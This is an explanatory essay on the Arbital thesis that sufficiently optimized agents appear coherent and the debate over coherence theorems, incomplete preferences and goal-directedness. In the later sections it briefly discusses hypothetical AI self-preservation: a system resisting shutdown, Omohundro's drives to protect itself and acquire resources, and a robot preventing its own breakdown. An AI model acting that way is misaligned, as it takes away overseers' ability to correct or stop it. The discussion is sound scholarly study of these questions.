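# "Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent": the Arbital thesis and the debate over it

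## What does the proposition claim, and how does its argument run?

The proposition that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent is a prediction about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will behave. Optimization here means any process that shapes an agent towards better results, such as training, redesign by programmers, or changes the agent makes to itself. According to the argument, a strong and general enough process of this kind removes any inconsistency in the agent's choices that humans could have predicted, because such inconsistencies make its results worse. If this is right, people can predict something about how a very capable AI system will behave without knowing how its builders will design it.

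The argument comes from *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on the wiki Arbital. Its main author is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose name appears beside it in Arbital's page index, *By Editor*. Arbital's founders hoped to build a successor to Wikipedia, and its contributors wrote mostly about mathematics and AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems safe and beneficial to run. The project ended in 2017. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates the alignment material to about 2015 to 2017. The proposition probably dates from early in that period, since one of its premises comes from a companion page, *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, which Yudkowsky and alexei last updated on 17 December 2015. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*,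 the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong had worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages into the forum's wiki by February 2025. Editors still revise the text there, and Yudkowsky and Mateusz Bagiński are among the editors of a November 2025 version of the companion page.

### The terms

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a fair coin toss between outcomes with utilities of 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5.

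An agent is coherent if its choices maximize expected utility for some utility function and some set of probabilities. The agent need not contain these numbers or calculate with them, as long as an observer could describe its choices this way. Yudkowsky also requires the agent's beliefs to obey the rules of probability, and he calls agents that meet both standards "Bayesian".

A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. An observer can therefore recognize a dominated strategy as a mistake without knowing how the agent weighs one good against another.

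### What inconsistency costs

Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, it pays $50 for a taxi to San Francisco, another $50 to go on to San Jose, and another $50 to return to Berkeley. Each ride takes the agent to a city it prefers to the one it left, but it ends up where it started with $150 less. Yudkowsky adapted the example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

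No utility function over the three cities fits these preferences. It would have to give San Francisco a higher number than Berkeley, San Jose a higher number than San Francisco, and Berkeley a higher number than San Jose, which would make Berkeley's number higher than itself. Yudkowsky uses money to judge whether the agent is worse off, since its ranking of the cities gives no stable standard. As long as the agent consistently prefers more money to less, or more of something that money can buy, staying in Berkeley dominates the round trip, because the agent ends up in the same city and keeps its $150. Economists and philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, because the agent finds each trade acceptable but the series leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

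People have inconsistent preferences too. Yudkowsky notes that experimenters can reliably elicit circular preferences in the laboratory, especially if they mix the questions that reveal the circle with other questions.

His other example, about risk, simplifies a puzzle named after the French economist Maurice Allais. An experimenter offers one group of subjects a choice between gambles 1A and 1B, and offers a second group, drawn at random from the same pool, a choice between 2A and 2B.

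| Gamble | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1B | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 2A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2B | 91% | 0% | 9% |

Most people in the first group take the sure million. Most people in the second take 2B, and so give up one percentage point of probability for a prize five times as large. Either choice could come from an agent that maximizes expected utility, but the pair could not. Write U(1) and U(5) for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and set the utility of nothing at zero, which is harmless because the scale has no natural starting point. To prefer 1A to 1B, an agent needs

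U(1) > 0.9 × U(5).

To prefer 2B to 2A, it needs

0.09 × U(5) > 0.1 × U(1).

Multiplying the second line by ten gives 0.9 × U(5) > U(1), which contradicts the first. On its own, the preference for 1A would mean only that the agent values the step from nothing to $1 million more than nine times as much as the further step to $5 million. The experiment shows that some people are inconsistent, but not which ones, because no subject faces both choices. For instance, if 60% of people would take 1A and 60% would take 2B, at least 20% would take both.

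Some people took Allais's result as a sign that the axioms of expected utility were wrong. Yudkowsky responds by showing how the same pair of preferences can make an agent lose money. In his example, a switch determines whether the agent plays gamble 2A or 2B. The switch is set to A, but the agent prefers 2B, so it pays one cent to move the switch to B. The outcome depends on two ten-sided dice, which give a number from 00 to 99. Gamble 2A pays on 90 to 99, and gamble 2B on 91 to 99. The experimenter rolls the die for the tens digit first, and it comes up 9. Now 2A is a certain $1 million and 2B is a 90% chance of $5 million, which is the same choice as between 1A and 1B. The agent now prefers A, so it pays a second cent to move the switch back.

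The agent would have done better to leave the switch alone. After a 9, it has the same sure million as before, minus two cents. After any other digit, both gambles pay nothing and the agent has lost one cent. But the loss depends on the agent taking each offer as it comes. An agent that foresaw its own change of mind would keep the first cent, because paying it gains nothing.

Yudkowsky treats the two cases as instances of a general pattern and cites a large family of theorems in support. The best known are the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives expected utility from a few axioms about preference, and the Dutch book theorems, which show that agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept sets of bets that lose whatever happens. In his view, no rival account of rational choice has comparable support. Critics dispute how much the theorems prove, and Rohin Shah,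 an AI safety researcher, objects that coherence would in any case be little evidence about whether an agent pursues goals.

### How optimization removes the losses

Advanced agents might remain inconsistent even if every inconsistency exposes them to losses. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) says that an entity whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility is liable to lose things it values, but that it does not follow that advanced AI systems must obey the axioms. The argument therefore also needs something that removes the inconsistencies.

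Yudkowsky expects almost any strong form of optimization to remove behavior that produces clear losses. An agent with inconsistent, shifting drives may still notice that it has spent $150 on taxis and ended up where it started, and change itself to avoid repeating this. Its programmers may notice first, since they don't want to pay for the taxis either. In reinforcement learning, where training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, a version of the agent that wastes less should, other things being equal, earn more. The same goes for any process that selects agents by a measure of fitness. The process only has to respond to clear losses in particular cases, so nobody needs to recognize the behavior as irrational or know a theorem. A sufficiently advanced agent would presumably also grasp the general pattern, as humans already have.

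This part of the argument is a claim about tendencies. Yudkowsky expects a dominated behavior to disappear other things being equal, and only if the agent or the process that shapes it can eliminate the behavior with a reasonable amount of computation. He also allows that some kind of optimization might produce a highly capable agent yet be certain to overlook one form of incoherence. For example, a training process might never put the agent in a situation where that incoherence led to a worse outcome. Even then, the incoherence would last only if the agent's own internal optimization also left it in place, since the agent would otherwise modify itself to remove it.

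### Why the claim says "appear"

Perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent can do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the conjunction rule of probability, by which two statements together can never be more probable than one of them alone: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Let A be a theorem and B a lemma, an intermediate result that helps greatly to prove A. An agent might say 30% when asked how likely A is. If it is then asked about A and B together, it sees how B would lead to a proof, and might say 50%.

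The agent has not quite broken the rule. Its estimate for A also rises once it has thought of B, so it never considers the conjunction more likely than A at any single moment. But a human who recorded its answers could object that it gave one probability to A and later a higher one to A and B, without receiving new evidence from outside. Every agent with limited computing power is open to such objections, so the claim that advanced agents will simply be coherent is false.

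Yudkowsky considers two weaker claims that might still hold. One is that there is some bounded standard of rationality, suited to agents with limited computing power, that advanced agents will strictly obey as far as humans can tell. Such a standard would have to include a theory of logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. He finds this claim quite plausible but concedes that not specifying the standard leaves a large gap in it.

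The other claim, on which he thinks any practical conclusions should rest, is that humans will not be able to predict a specific, large violation of coherence by an advanced agent. If a violation is simple enough for humans to work out beforehand, the agent can work it out too and avoid it. If it is significant enough for humans to care about, it should do enough damage that avoiding it is worth the agent's effort.

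This version of the thesis is relative to the observer. An agent could have any number of inconsistencies that a more intelligent observer would spot, as long as humans cannot foresee them. The one-line description in the Arbital index makes the similar point that a person who could think as well as a superintelligence would have to be at least that smart. The thesis therefore gives no reason to expect coherence from systems whose mistakes people can still foresee, or from capable systems in areas where they remain weak.

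### Where the argument could fail

The reason about damage is the less secure of the two behind the claim about prediction. Yudkowsky accepts that an inconsistency could survive if it does the agent no harm, even though humans may find it striking, because removing it would not be worth even a tiny amount of computation. Such an inconsistency would be of little use to anyone who wanted to exploit the agent, because if it really is harmless, nobody can use it to bring about an outcome the agent likes less than one it could have had, or to make the agent spend resources it would otherwise have kept.

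The argument ends with a further inference, which Yudkowsky himself points out. Because humans cannot predict any specific violation of coherence, he concludes that they should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. He knows of no relevant case in which this goes wrong. But failing to predict particular errors is weak evidence that there are none. People often cannot tell which mistake an erratic person will make next, yet it would be unwise to plan on that person making none. The inference is safer when the earlier steps have already given independent reason to think that the agent no longer makes errors that hurt its performance.

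The space of possible minds is also very large, and Yudkowsky thinks it highly probable that at least some designs are exceptions to the argument. These systems would be highly optimized, or would choose to stay as they are on reflection, yet would look to humans as if they systematically depart from the Bayesian standard. The thesis describes what to expect by default, so a single exotic counterexample would not refute it.

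Another possibility is that something better than probability theory and decision theory exists, and that an agent using it would look incoherent by the present standard. Such a theory may exist in principle even if nobody has proposed a convincing one, and humans have not been around long enough to rule that out. Yudkowsky adds that this possibility alone would not let anyone predict that an advanced agent will be incoherent. A person would also have to know the better theory, and the theory would have to send agents on something like the taxi ride from Berkeley back to Berkeley. He still takes the possibility seriously, partly because no real agent can apply probability theory and decision theory exactly. An advanced agent will at best use some approximation to them, and nobody knows which.

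Finally, an agent could be powerful without having undergone enough optimization of the right kind. Yudkowsky's example is a system whose makers apply a great deal of computing power to a fixed set of known algorithms, then somehow prevent the system from modifying itself or creating other agents. Such a system might think very effectively and still be predictably incoherent.

Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* is about how likely this exception is. Yudkowsky gives two arguments, either of which would be enough to rule it out. First, the practical ways to build a powerful agent tend to involve strong, general optimization, so most agents powerful enough to matter will already have gone through it. Second, an agent that powerful can be expected to optimize itself. Developers would have to defeat both arguments to build the exceptional system. Yudkowsky considers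 the second harder to defeat, because that would require either limits on what the agent can do or corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction from its makers.

Arbital let users attach probabilities to claims. Yudkowsky gave 75% to one premise of the thesis, that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been subject to strong, general optimization pressures. His personal estimate leaves a 25% chance that the argument does not apply to the agents that matter most, even before accounting for the other loopholes.

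The premise is also vague. A commenter on the Arbital page considers several meanings of "strong" and "general", and doubts that selecting for powerful agents would leave mainly those that had been under such pressure. "Optimized" is no clearer. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network, is both known and highly optimized for its task, so it is not obvious why a system built from known algorithms should count as unoptimized. Yudkowsky most likely means pressure on the agent's behavior as a whole, across many situations, and not the efficiency of its parts. On that reading, the 75% is at least about something definite, though it is still hard to say how much pressure would be sufficient.

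### What Yudkowsky concludes from it

Yudkowsky's conclusions depend on how confident one is in the thesis. If it is very likely to be true, forecasts about advanced agents in general should not depict them as visibly and specifically incoherent. For example, it would be a poor forecast that humans will defeat a superintelligent system by leading it through a predictable circle of bad trades.

If the thesis is not extremely probable, exceptions are possible, and developers might want one. If an incoherent design turned out to be necessary or helpful for safety, they might be able to build it, though with difficulty. They would have to resist both the optimization that produces the agent and any optimization that the agent applies to itself or to other agents it creates. The route that Yudkowsky considers possible is to build the system from known algorithms and bar it from changing itself.

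Because of the same uncertainty, he warns developers not to let a project's safety depend on the assumption that an advanced agent will become coherent, unless they have further safeguards or a fallback. In particular, a safe development method should not fail catastrophically if an unknown theory turns out to be superior to probability theory or decision theory.

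## Do coherence theorems show that an unexploitable agent maximizes expected utility?

Yudkowsky's case depends on theorems that he thinks connect avoiding losses with maximizing expected utility. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* loosely defines these as theorems showing that an agent incurs some penalty unless its beliefs or behavior can be viewed as consistent in some way. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introductory essay he wrote for Arbital and posted to LessWrong in 2019. In it, he claims that an agent whose choices do not fit expected utility is always following some dominated strategy.

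One of Yudkowsky's examples is Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she would have done better not to trade. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most two. Yudkowsky claims more generally that if no set of relative values fits Alice's trades, she could have traded differently and ended up with more fruit.

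He notes that such demonstrations are only intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. For choices under uncertainty, he thinks the real argument is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he admits he cannot reduce to a simple demonstration. The case therefore depends on what the theorems establish.

### Theorems about preferences

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. An observer can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

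- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any lottery Z and any probability p between 0 and 1. Mixing the same alternative into both options does not change which one it prefers.
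- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z. This rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth a modest gain.

The theorem connects two descriptions of the same preferences and does not cover trades, losses or exploitation. Showing that an agent can lose by violating an axiom requires a further argument, which the taxi example tries to provide for transitivity and the Allais example for independence.

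In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro tried to supply the whole argument by deriving expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), thinks this paper is probably the origin of the claim that only agents that maximize expected utility are safe from exploitation. He finds two gaps in the derivation. First, Omohundro leaves out completeness, so he assumes that preferences without cycles must form a full ranking. But an agent could prefer A to B and B to C and have no preference between A and C, in which case its preferences contain no cycle but don't rank all three options. Second, Omohundro leaves out continuity. His argument about risk is a simplified version of a 1987 argument by Green, who assumed every axiom except independence.

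Leonard Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences, instead of taking the probabilities as given. But it too assumes completeness, and it does not mention dominated strategies. It may not even exclude them. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a post based on joint work with Jingni Yang, proves that under Savage's axioms some dominated acts have the same expected utility as the acts that dominate them.

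Savage counted any set of states of the world as an event, and his axioms require infinitely many states. If the states can be listed one by one, each must have probability zero, though together they have probability one. Suppose one act beats another by one unit of utility in the first state, half a unit in the second, a third in the third, and so on. The first act is better in every state. But the first thousand states have a combined probability of zero, and in the rest its advantage is less than a thousandth of a unit, so the expected utilities differ by less than a thousandth. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a thousand, so the two acts have equal expected utility. This is a problem for anyone who cites Savage's theorem as a guarantee against dominated choices. It is no objection to ordinary uses of expected utility, because mathematicians can avoid it by restricting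 which sets of states count as events and using the usual rules for infinite sums of probabilities.

### Theorems about beliefs and policies

Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, which follow from beliefs that break the rules of probability. In an example adapted from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, someone buys and sells three kinds of ticket, each of which pays $1. The first pays if it rains and costs 60 cents. The second pays if it is windy and costs 70 cents, with a refund if it does not rain. The third pays if it is both rainy and windy and costs 20 cents, although the first two prices imply a price of 42 cents. An opponent who sells this person ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third gains $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, with or without wind.

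The argument assumes that the agent buys and sells any number of bets at one price and values every dollar equally. Yudkowsky accepts that this is unrealistic and treats it as shorthand for a longer argument. More importantly, Thornley points out that Dutch book arguments constrain only the agent's beliefs, so an agent with coherent probabilities could still have preferences that violate any of the four axioms.

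The complete class theorem comes closer to what Yudkowsky needs. By this theorem, a policy for choosing actions based on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities that are all above zero. For example, suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 6 in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. Neither choice dominates the other. A person who carries the umbrella acts as if the chance of rain were at least 40%, and one who leaves it acts as if the chance were at most 40%.

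However, the set-up assumes the values 6, 10 and 0. Arbital's statement of the theorem starts from "a quantitative utility function on outcomes". The theorem can show that an agent with a utility function must also act as if it had probabilities, but not that an agent must have a utility function.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley concludes that the usual argument has a false premise, because no theorem its proponents cite shows that agents who cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments reach roughly this conclusion, but they are not theorems, because they rely on substantive assumptions about how agents choose. He focuses on completeness because an agent with incomplete preferences cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility.

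Completeness is not trivial, because an agent that has to choose between two options may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. Suppose an agent does not care which of two pots it gets, each holding ten dollar bills. If someone adds a dollar to one pot, the agent will want that pot, so it was indifferent before. Now suppose it must choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. Adding a dollar to the egg may well not make it prefer the egg. In that case the agent has a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete, though it may still pick one of the two, perhaps at random.

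Call the egg A, the egg minus a dollar A−, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. It can keep A or move on to a second choice between B and A−. It may move on, because it does not prefer A to B. It may then take A−, because it does not prefer B to A−. If it does both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A, even though it knew both choices in advance.

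The agent need not lose, however. Thornley suggests that it never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it gives up A, it must then take B over A−. His proof that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences assumes that strict preference is transitive, that the agent knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backward from its later choices to its earlier ones. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by ruling out B, as worse than A, and leaving C, which is worse than B. But by transitivity C would also be worse than A, so both options would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

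A commenter found a case where the policy is too strict. Suppose an agent turns down one gamble for a better one, which then goes badly. The agent should be free to accept a slightly worse version of the first gamble if that beats what it now has. Thornley agreed and limited the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing relevant since turning the option down.

### Should past options matter?

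Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), rejects this way out. He defends Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Once A is gone, having passed it up gives no reason to refuse A−. He concludes that the mistake comes earlier, when the agent moves on from A and so risks A− with no prospect of anything it prefers to A. Rational agents, he argues, take the precaution of stopping at A. He then uses that precaution to build a money pump that forces the loss. The agent starts with A. A−− is worse than A−, B− is worse than B, and gaps separate every version of A from every version of B.

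| Step | The agent can take | Or it can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | go on to step 2 |
| 2 | A−− | go on to step 3 |
| 3 | B | go on to step 4 |
| 4 | B− | keep A |

At step 4 the agent might do either. Continuing past step 3 therefore risks leaving it with B− and would not get it anything it prefers to B, so at step 3 it would take B. Step 2 then becomes a choice between A−− and B, and the agent might take either. Continuing past step 1 therefore risks leaving it with A−− and would not get it anything it prefers to A−. So the cautious agent takes A− at step 1, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

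Thornley's policy removes the risks that this reasoning depends on. An agent that has turned down B will not take B−, and one that has turned down A− will not take A−−, so it can safely go on. Gustafsson recognizes that an agent bound to follow such a tie-breaking rule would escape the argument, and he responds by defending separability as a requirement of rationality.

Even if he is right about rationality, a forecast about AI needs a different premise, that advanced agents will in fact ignore the options they have passed up, and there is little reason to expect this. The process that Yudkowsky describes responds to losses, and an agent can stop these losses either by completing its preferences or by remembering what it turned down. Remembering takes resources, which one commenter on Thornley's post thought an agent might put to better use. That would be a reason to expect fewer gaps in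 agents' preferences, but the reason does not come from a theorem about dominated strategies.

Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms (transitivity, independence and continuity) all depend on completeness, and he describes his argument for continuity as only almost a money-pump argument. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) separately argues that an agent can drop independence without becoming exploitable.

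### Replies about what counts as a coherence theorem

Several commenters objected to Thornley's title. One compared it to denying that there are voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the others clearly count as coherence theorems on Arbital's looser definition. Thornley is willing to give up the label, but he replies that the argument about AI fails either way, because no theorems meet the strict definition and those that meet the loose one do not support the conclusion. His reply seems right, and his strict definition matches what Yudkowsky claims about dominated strategies in his essay.

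A commenter also objected that nobody believes every advanced AI will behave exactly like an expected utility maximizer, since a powerful system might deviate in some trivial case that never arises. But Thornley denies a weaker claim, that any agent that doesn't behave like an expected utility maximizer would follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

Another reply is that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem was never the main one. Thornley quotes a review of Yudkowsky's essay that calls the complete class theorem and Savage's theorem the primary results, because they do not take probabilities as given. That is an advantage, but both theorems still assume complete preferences, which is the point in dispute.

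### Has the agent completed its preferences in effect?

The most serious objection, from a commenter on Thornley's post, is that an agent that sticks to its past choices will come to look as if its preferences were complete. This matters because Yudkowsky's thesis is about how agents appear. Thornley partly agrees. Once the agent has chosen A over B, it must act as if it preferred A to B−, but it can still have a gap between A and B, or between A and a slightly improved B. After enough varied choices it would have to act as if its preferences were complete, though it might take a very long time to make those choices, or never make them.

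John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with incomplete preferences follow dominated strategies. In later comments, Wentworth describes such an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function. If the members would gain by trading with one another, he expects the agent to commit in advance to act as if they had traded.

For example, suppose one member cares only about apples and the other only about oranges. A coin toss will decide whether the agent can swap one orange for ten apples or one apple for ten oranges. Each swap hurts one member, so the agent might refuse whichever it is offered. But a plan to accept either swap gains 4.5 apples and 4.5 oranges on average, so both members prefer it to a plan of refusing. The agent could also plan to accept only one of the swaps. Each of these three plans is best at some exchange rate between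 apples and oranges, but refusing both swaps is not best at any rate. More generally, as long as an agent can randomize between plans, any plan that no other plan beats for every member maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) replies to Wentworth and Lorell with a rule for choosing whole plans. At each point, the agent sets aside any plan that it likes less than another available plan, then any that was worse than another such plan earlier on, and picks freely among the rest. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. This covers a case that Thornley's policy alone does not settle, in which the agent keeps A although moving on would have let it choose an improved A. Instead of full transitivity, the proofs require only that no cycle of preferences contains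 a strict one.

Wentworth objects that the rule only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answers that an agent's choices do not reveal everything it would have been willing to choose. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. An observer can then predict where it will end up, but the mule still does not prefer hay to water.

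An observer can detect this difference by watching the agent choose more than once, each time from a fresh start. Suppose the agent sometimes picks the egg and sometimes the album, still does so when the egg comes with an extra dollar, and always takes the egg with the dollar over the egg without it. No utility function fits all three patterns, because the first two would make the album equal in value to both versions of the egg, while the third makes one version better than the other. A single well-planned course of action can fit a utility function, as Wentworth says, but one function may not fit everything the agent is disposed to do.

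Petersen also sets a limit on how far the gaps can close when an agent discovers choices it had not foreseen. If no new outcomes become available, the gaps do not close at all. If new outcomes do become available, and the agent can rank outcomes within certain classes but not across them, it can still choose any of the best members of each class. If the outcomes are eggs and albums that come with various sums of money, the agent would learn to reject the worse offers of each kind but could still choose either the best egg offer or the best album offer.

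Wentworth and Petersen did not settle whether this is enough for Thornley's intended use, an AI system with no preference about when people shut it down. Wentworth worries that a system that had picked a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button would then resist anyone who tried. But he accepts that the desired behavior would reveal a gap in the system's preferences, because the system would spend nothing to affect whether anyone presses the button, yet would spend resources to get better outcomes in either case.

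Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) proves a theorem about behavior alone, without trades or adversaries. In its setting, an agent moves between states over a fixed number of steps, with no uncertainty, and only the final state has value. Some policies are optimal only if every final state is equally valuable. For example, if the agent can reach any state from any other but always stays where it is, it passes up every alternative to each state, so no state can be better than any other if this policy is optimal. The theorem shows that such policies are exactly those whose choices between final states conflict in a chain that links all of those states.

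This is a genuine theorem, and it shows that requiring an agent's behavior to fit a utility function over final states rules out some behavior, whereas a utility function that could assign value to every step along the way would fit any behavior. But it does not show that an agent loses anything if its behavior doesn't fit a utility function over final states. An agent with preferential gaps between all the states could stay put and never end up in a state it likes less than one it could have had. Wentworth and Lorell also say that their proof fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in.

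### The thesis without completeness

An agent with incomplete preferences is still constrained. Robert Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), drops completeness from a standard axiom system and shows that a set of expected utilities can represent the resulting preferences. The agent prefers one option to another when the first has higher expected utility under every member of the set.

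Philosophers still disagree about how such an agent should handle risk. Suppose one gamble yields the egg on heads and the album on tails, while another yields the album plus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails. However the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two prizes. But the second gamble offers the same chances of getting the egg or the album, with a dollar added to each. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that the agent must prefer the second gamble.

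A weaker version of the thesis therefore still holds. Humans should not be able to predict that a sufficiently optimized agent will follow a plan when every utility function in its set favors another available plan. This version still rules out the taxi rides, as long as the agent consistently prefers more money to less. It does not imply that a single utility function describes the agent, or that the agent will always choose the same way between options separated by a gap.

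## Does having a consistent utility function make an agent goal-directed?

Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that an agent can maximize expected utility without pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense. Many people are alarmed by the prospect that every advanced AI system will look like an expected utility maximizer, because they picture a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the harm to humans. Shah's argument implies that this alarm would not follow even if the theorems established everything Yudkowsky wants from them, including complete preferences.

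Shah accepts that an agent that departs from expected utility is following a dominated strategy, a claim Thornley later disputed. He also accepts Yudkowsky's claim that people should not expect to notice exploitable failures of coherence in a superintelligent agent. But he denies that danger follows from coherence. In his view, the familiar problems with expected utility maximizers are problems with goal-directed behavior, or with systems built to maximize an explicit reward, and coherence implies neither.

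Goal-directed behavior is, roughly, behavior that steers towards certain outcomes across varied circumstances. Participants in the debate have not agreed on a formal definition, and Shah deliberately relies on intuition instead. He also distinguishes two reasons to expect AI systems to have goals. In his post he argues against the first, that intelligence by itself implies goals, but not the second, that humans are likely to build systems that have them.

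### A utility function for any behavior

Shah starts from an agent's policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history (the whole sequence of states and actions, not just the state at one moment). He then defines a utility function that gives the agent 1 for each step when it follows the policy and 0 for each step when it doesn't. No behavior can score higher than following the policy, so the policy maximizes expected utility.

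A shortened version of the taxi example shows how little it takes to have a consistent utility function. An agent starts in Berkeley with $150. At each of three steps, it either pays $50 to ride to the next city (San Francisco, then San Jose, then back to Berkeley) or stays put for free. Two actions over three steps give eight possible histories. If the agent's policy is to ride every time, it earns one unit of utility per ride.

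| History | Final city | Money left | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rides | Berkeley | $0 | 3 |
| Two rides and one stay (three possible orders) | San Jose | $50 | 2 |
| One ride and two stays (three possible orders) | San Francisco | $100 | 1 |
| Three stays | Berkeley | $150 | 0 |

This function ranks the full circle highest and staying at home lowest. A function that instead gives the agent 1 for riding at the first step, 1 for staying at the second and 1 for riding at the third makes "ride, stay, ride" the best history. A function can be built the same way for each of the eight histories, so an observer who knows only that the agent maximizes expected utility for some function over histories cannot rule out any of them.

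The recipe also covers what the agent would have done if things had gone differently. There are seven points where the agent might have to choose: one at the start, two after the first step and four after the second. That makes 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, and each is optimal for its own utility function.

Someone who co-wrote an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out a technical gap. If some histories are longer than others, an agent might deviate from its policy once to avoid ending early, then collect more utility over the extra steps. The utility function should therefore assign zero utility to every step after the first deviation.

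### What counts as an outcome

Now let utility depend only on the agent's final city and the money it has left, with more money always better in the same city. The eight histories reduce to the four outcomes in the table. Three rides leave the agent in Berkeley with nothing, and three stays leave it there with $150. Staying is therefore better than circling however the agent values the cities, so paying to travel in a circle is again a violation.

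The other seven histories remain possible. An agent that likes San Jose enough will ride twice, one that likes San Francisco enough will ride once, and one that likes Berkeley best will stay home. Even ruling out the circle depends on the assumption about money, because an agent indifferent between all four outcomes could ride three times without contradiction.

How we judge the circle therefore depends on what counts as an outcome. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes the set of outcomes as given, so it does not determine what they are. Shah thinks the theorem is more interesting when the outcomes are states of the world at a particular time, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function will take that form.

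In a later comment, Shah describes the theorem as a way to summarize choices compactly. Recording an agent's choice between every pair of eight outcomes takes 28 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the eight is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over the eight outcomes, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, eight utilities summarize all its choices. The theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes get high utilities, and whether an AI system is dangerous depends mostly on which ones do.

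He also appeals to intuition, arguing that if advanced AI is dangerous, it should also be dangerous in a world without chance, where the system can predict everything perfectly. In that world the axioms about lotteries are irrelevant, and the theorem requires little more than a transitive ranking. It would be strange if a conclusion about human extinction followed from transitivity.

### Behavior without a goal

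Shah gives three examples of agents that maximize expected utility but seem to have no goals: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. He argues that nobody can exploit them, because it is hard to see them as having preferences that a bad trade could frustrate.

Shah's twitching robot is a random number generator wired to some motors. It is easy to confuse with a robot that wants to twitch, which might be dangerous, as one commenter noted, because it would have a reason to prevent its own breakdown and perhaps to gather resources for that purpose. If Shah's robot breaks, it stops twitching, and the utility function that fits its behavior assigns value to a breakdown at exactly that moment.

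One might object that such agents are not intelligent. Shah replies that a system could have an accurate model of the world, and know how to bring about various results, without this knowledge affecting what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about the people who build AI and doesn't follow from coherence.

The same gap appears in arguments that use expected utility to predict catastrophe. Omohundro argued that AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, since these help with almost any goal. But he defined an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals, so he assumed what the coherence argument would need to prove. Another common argument is that a slightly wrong utility function could be disastrous. This is plausible if the error is about something like whether people care that their experiences are real. But if the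 function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, a slight error might just give a 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, which would not be a disaster.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses a connection. He calls a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximizer. A person can predict a chess program's moves more easily by asking what would win than by working through its code. Modeling the twitching robot this way is less useful, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the world and then looks up which twitches have utility 1.

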